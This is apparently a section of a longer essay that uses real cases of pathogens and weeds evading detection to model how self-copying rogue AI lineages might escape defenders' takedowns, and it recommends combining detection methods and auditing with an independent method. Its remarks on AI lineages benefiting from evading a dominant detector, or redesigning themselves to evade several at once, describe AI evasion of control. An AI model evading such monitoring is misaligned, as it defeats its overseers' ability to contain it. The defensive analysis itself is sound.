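In 2006 researchers in Sweden discovered a variant of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, that widely used tests from Abbott and Roche could not detect. Those tests looked for a stretch of DNA where the variant was missing 377 base pairs. Sweden's other common test, from Becton Dickinson, looked for a different stretch and detected the variant normally. Almost every county had chosen one kind of test or the other before anybody knew about the variant, which created something close to a natural experiment.

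In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) analysed samples from 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007. The variant accounted for 20% to 64% of cases in the eight counties with Abbott or Roche tests, and for 7% to 19% in the four with Becton Dickinson's. A positive test leads to treatment and a search for the patient's sexual partners, so it works much like a takedown. The Abbott and Roche tests missed the variant, so people who had it and took one of those tests got neither and could go on infecting others.

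*The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), a review, concludes that the variant was as biologically fit as ordinary strains, so evading the tests seems to have carried no biological disadvantage. It attributes the variant's rapid spread to missed diagnoses and to its arrival among people who passed infections on frequently. Because of the second factor, the gap between counties may overstate the effect of the tests. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Dalarna, the county with 64%, may also have had the variant longer than the others.

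Counties began to change their tests in late 2006. Researchers then tracked the variant in four counties from 2007 to 2015, using 5,101 positive samples. Its share fell from 56% to 6.5% in the two counties that had used Roche tests, and from 19% to 5.2% in the two that had used Becton Dickinson tests.

The change of tests cannot easily explain the whole decline. If the variant was as fit as its rivals, its share should have levelled off once clinics could detect both. Its share also fell in counties whose tests had always detected it. Those counties may have been receiving infections from their neighbours, and travellers may have kept bringing in ordinary strains from abroad, where the variant was rare. These are guesses, but the variant's share clearly stopped growing once every county could detect it. Researchers typed 15 samples of the variant from 2015 and found that they matched earlier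 ones genetically, so there was no sign that it had changed again.

Another variant escaped a different test in 2019. *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* reports that a one-letter mutation kept it from being detected by a test used on about half of Norway's chlamydia samples. Norwegian laboratories using that test promptly added others with different targets. In the Swedish county of Örebro, *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) found that the test had missed only two of 158 positive cases that spring. The number may have been low because the variant had only recently arrived there, but laboratories with a second test available could deal with it before it became common.

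### Malaria parasites without the telltale protein

Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect HRP2, a protein it releases into the blood. Of the 85 tests for this parasite that met the World Health Organization's standards between 2013 and 2018, 83 detected HRP2 (Chaudhry, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022, *Modelling the epidemiology of malaria and spread of HRP2-negative Plasmodium falciparum*). Parasites that lack the gene for HRP2 can survive, and often produce a negative result.

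In Eritrea, *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* found parasites missing the HRP2 gene in 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another in 2016. In neighbouring Ethiopia, *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) enrolled 12,572 people with symptoms of malaria and estimated that tests relying on HRP2 would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the missing gene. The DNA beside the deletion was almost identical across parasites, which is what biologists expect when a single deletion has spread recently and fast.

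*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that parasites with deletions were circulating before the tests were in wide use, so testing probably did not create them but could select for them. A rogue AI lineage could likewise benefit from a feature it happened to have when defenders chose their detection method.

Hiding does seem to put the parasites at a disadvantage, but a small one. In *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of malaria transmission to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia and estimated that a parasite without the gene contributes 96.4% as much to new infections each day as an ordinary one. Laboratory competitions had suggested a disadvantage of up to 10%. Both are proportionally smaller than the disadvantage in the worked example,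 where hiding cut the fast copier's growth by about 13%.

In the same model, selection for the deletion was strongest where malaria was uncommon. A likely reason is that people who catch malaria often become partly immune and carry parasites without symptoms, so nobody tests them. Where infections usually cause symptoms, more parasites are tested, so the deletion gives them a larger advantage. By analogy, a detection method that covers nearly every network would select for evasion more strongly than one that covers a few.

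This explanation does not fit South America well. Watson and colleagues note that parasites without the gene emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests. Either something else favoured them there or they spread by chance, and either could also explain part of their success elsewhere.

Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests in 2016. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 9.4% of 715 samples from 2019 lacked the gene. This figure can't be compared directly with the 81% and 42% from the two hospitals in 2016, because those hospitals had so few patients in 2019 that they supplied no samples. In one region with earlier figures, the share fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4%. Mihreteab and colleagues think the decline may be real, but differences in sampling and laboratory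 methods could also explain it.

Chaudhry and colleagues had to simulate what switching tests might achieve. They introduced one parasite without the HRP2 protein into a simulated village of 400 people. If the village kept using its HRP2 test, such parasites took over almost completely within 20 years. In other runs, the village switched tests once the HRP2 test missed a set share of cases. With low transmission, the parasites without HRP2 later died out in about half the runs if the village switched at 25% missed, but in only 11% if it switched at 75%.

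Lacking the protein did not reduce the simulated parasites' fitness, which helps explain why they so often survived the switch. A new test removed their advantage without putting them at a disadvantage. Defenders who changed their detection method late might likewise stop a hidden AI lineage from increasing its share of the population but still have many of its copies to remove.

### Weeds that look like crops

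Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, usually sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. One form grows upright with green stems, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* explains that farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out, which over hundreds of generations would have left the plants that looked most like rice.

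Geneticists who compared the two forms estimated that the mimic arose about 1,000 years ago in the Yangtze basin. They found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. Chinese records show that the region's population and demand for rice were growing around then, so farmers may have weeded more thoroughly. The genetic evidence for selection is good, but weeding's role is inferred from the history and the plants' appearance.

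The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing area of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a serious weed in the country. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines, which don't select for weeds that look like rice. The mimic may also have had fewer chances to establish itself there. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of Olsen's collaborators, lists as open questions whether herbicides are now undoing the mimicry and whether looking like rice puts the weed at a disadvantage in other ways.

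Some farmers now use cameras instead of human eyes to find weeds for spraying. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* describes greenhouse experiments in which a researcher named Coleman used an image-recognition algorithm to study whether ryegrass could evolve to resemble wheat. The resulting thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, reports that two generations of selection for wheat-like plants produced an inherited change in that direction, with an estimated heritability of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment selected for mimicry on purpose, so it shows that ryegrass can respond quickly to such a detector but not that cameras have had this effect in the field.

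### Why concealment won

In each case, one detection method dominated and a variant that escaped it did well. Sweden is the only case where researchers have documented both the variant's spread and a clear decline after the method changed. For malaria, the spread is well documented, but the evidence that switching methods helps comes mainly from simulation and one ambiguous survey. For barnyard grass, both the cause of the mimicry and the effect of mechanised farming are inferred.

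None of these variants is known to have escaped detection by reproducing more slowly. That fits Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that containment selects most strongly for the ability to get around it, and the digital moths that became better camouflaged as jays hunted them. But these tests were unlikely to favour slower reproduction, because they looked for features that had little to do with how fast the organism spread. The chlamydia tests looked for a piece of DNA and the malaria tests for a protein, so a slower strain of chlamydia with the usual DNA would still have tested positive.

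Researchers are also more likely to notice concealment than slower spread. When a variant escapes a test, patients with obvious symptoms test negative and somebody investigates. A strain that became slightly less infectious would probably go unnoticed, even if the change had helped it survive.

Chaudhry and colleagues' simulations offer a hint that causing less harm can protect a parasite from detection. In the long run, only about a tenth of infections with the evading parasite were dense enough to be likely to cause symptoms. Most carriers therefore never sought a test, and the parasites persisted after the village had switched to one that could detect them. The researchers suggest that the villagers' growing immunity kept the infections mild, in which case the parasites had not evolved to be less harmful. Whatever the cause, testing only people with symptoms misses mild infections.

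As in the earlier model, takedowns would favour AI variants that copy themselves more slowly only if defenders detected the copying itself, or something a variant could hide only by copying much more slowly.

### One shared method or several

Sharing detection rules helps security firms against a lineage they can recognise, but if they all rely on the same rule, they will all miss the same copies.

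Suppose defenders use method A, method B or both, and in every case remove ordinary copies at a rate of 0.10 a day. Evading one method reduces a variant's growth rate by 0.02 a day, and evading both reduces it by 0.04. Defenders never find a copy that evades every method in use. Copies spread freely between networks. The table shows how much faster or slower an evading variant grows than ordinary copies.

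| Methods in use | Variant that evades only A | Variant that evades A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A on every network | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| A on half the networks, B on the other half | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| A and B on every network | −0.02 | +0.06 |

If some networks use detection method A and others use B, a variant that evades only A still gains share, but more slowly. Similarly, in Sweden, the chlamydia variant reached up to 19% of cases even in counties whose tests could detect it. If every network uses both methods, the variant loses share, because hiding from A puts it at a disadvantage and B detects it anyway.

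Watson and colleagues draw the same distinction for malaria. They compare a test for two proteins to a combination of drugs, whereas using different tests in one population is more like giving different patients different drugs. A parasite that escapes one of those tests may well face another in the next person it infects. They say both approaches need field trials.

No choice of methods in the table helps against a variant that evades both. Combining the two removes the reward for evading only one, which makes it harder for a lineage to develop both kinds of evasion in separate steps. An AI that redesigned itself might not need separate steps, because it could change several things at once.

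A second method must also be reasonably good to remove the advantage of evading the first. If B removed A-evading copies at a rate of only 0.05 a day, they would still gain 0.03 a day on ordinary copies, even with both methods on every network. Watson and colleagues expect something similar with malaria. Tests for the main alternative protein are less sensitive, so a parasite without HRP2 would probably keep some advantage, though a much smaller one.

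### Ranking threats by reported incidents

Ranking lineages by reported incidents overrates noisy ones, as an earlier example showed, and the ranking can stay wrong for weeks. If the loud and hidden fast copiers from the first table each start with 1,000 copies, and every removal produces one report, defenders receive about 100 reports of the loud lineage and 40 of the hidden one on the first day. The hidden lineage does not overtake the loud one in reports until day 23, when it already has two and a half times as many copies.

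If defenders shift effort from the hidden lineage to the more visible one in response to the early reports, they increase the hidden lineage's advantage and delay the correction. A lineage their method missed entirely would never appear in the ranking.

Sweden's chlamydia figures were misleading both when they fell and when they rose. In the first half of 2004, about 7.8% of tests were positive in counties using Abbott or Roche tests, about the same as in counties using Becton Dickinson's. By the first half of 2006, the rate had fallen to 6.7% in the Abbott and Roche counties but had not fallen in the others. A health official who saw only the Abbott and Roche figures could have concluded that chlamydia was declining, in a year when, by one estimate, tests missed some 8,000 cases. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* reports 32,555 cases nationally in 2006 and 47,099 in 2007. Experts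 interpreted this 45% rise as laboratories catching up. Similarly, if reports of a rogue AI lineage jumped just after firms adopted a new detection rule, the lineage might not have grown at all.

The disagreement between the two groups of counties was a clue that something was escaping detection. Feleke and colleagues looked for such disagreements deliberately by giving each person two tests, one of which also detected a second protein. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for falciparum malaria, 361 did so only because of that second protein. Defenders against rogue AI could do something similar without using two methods everywhere, by running an independent method on a random sample of machines and counting the copies that their usual method missed.
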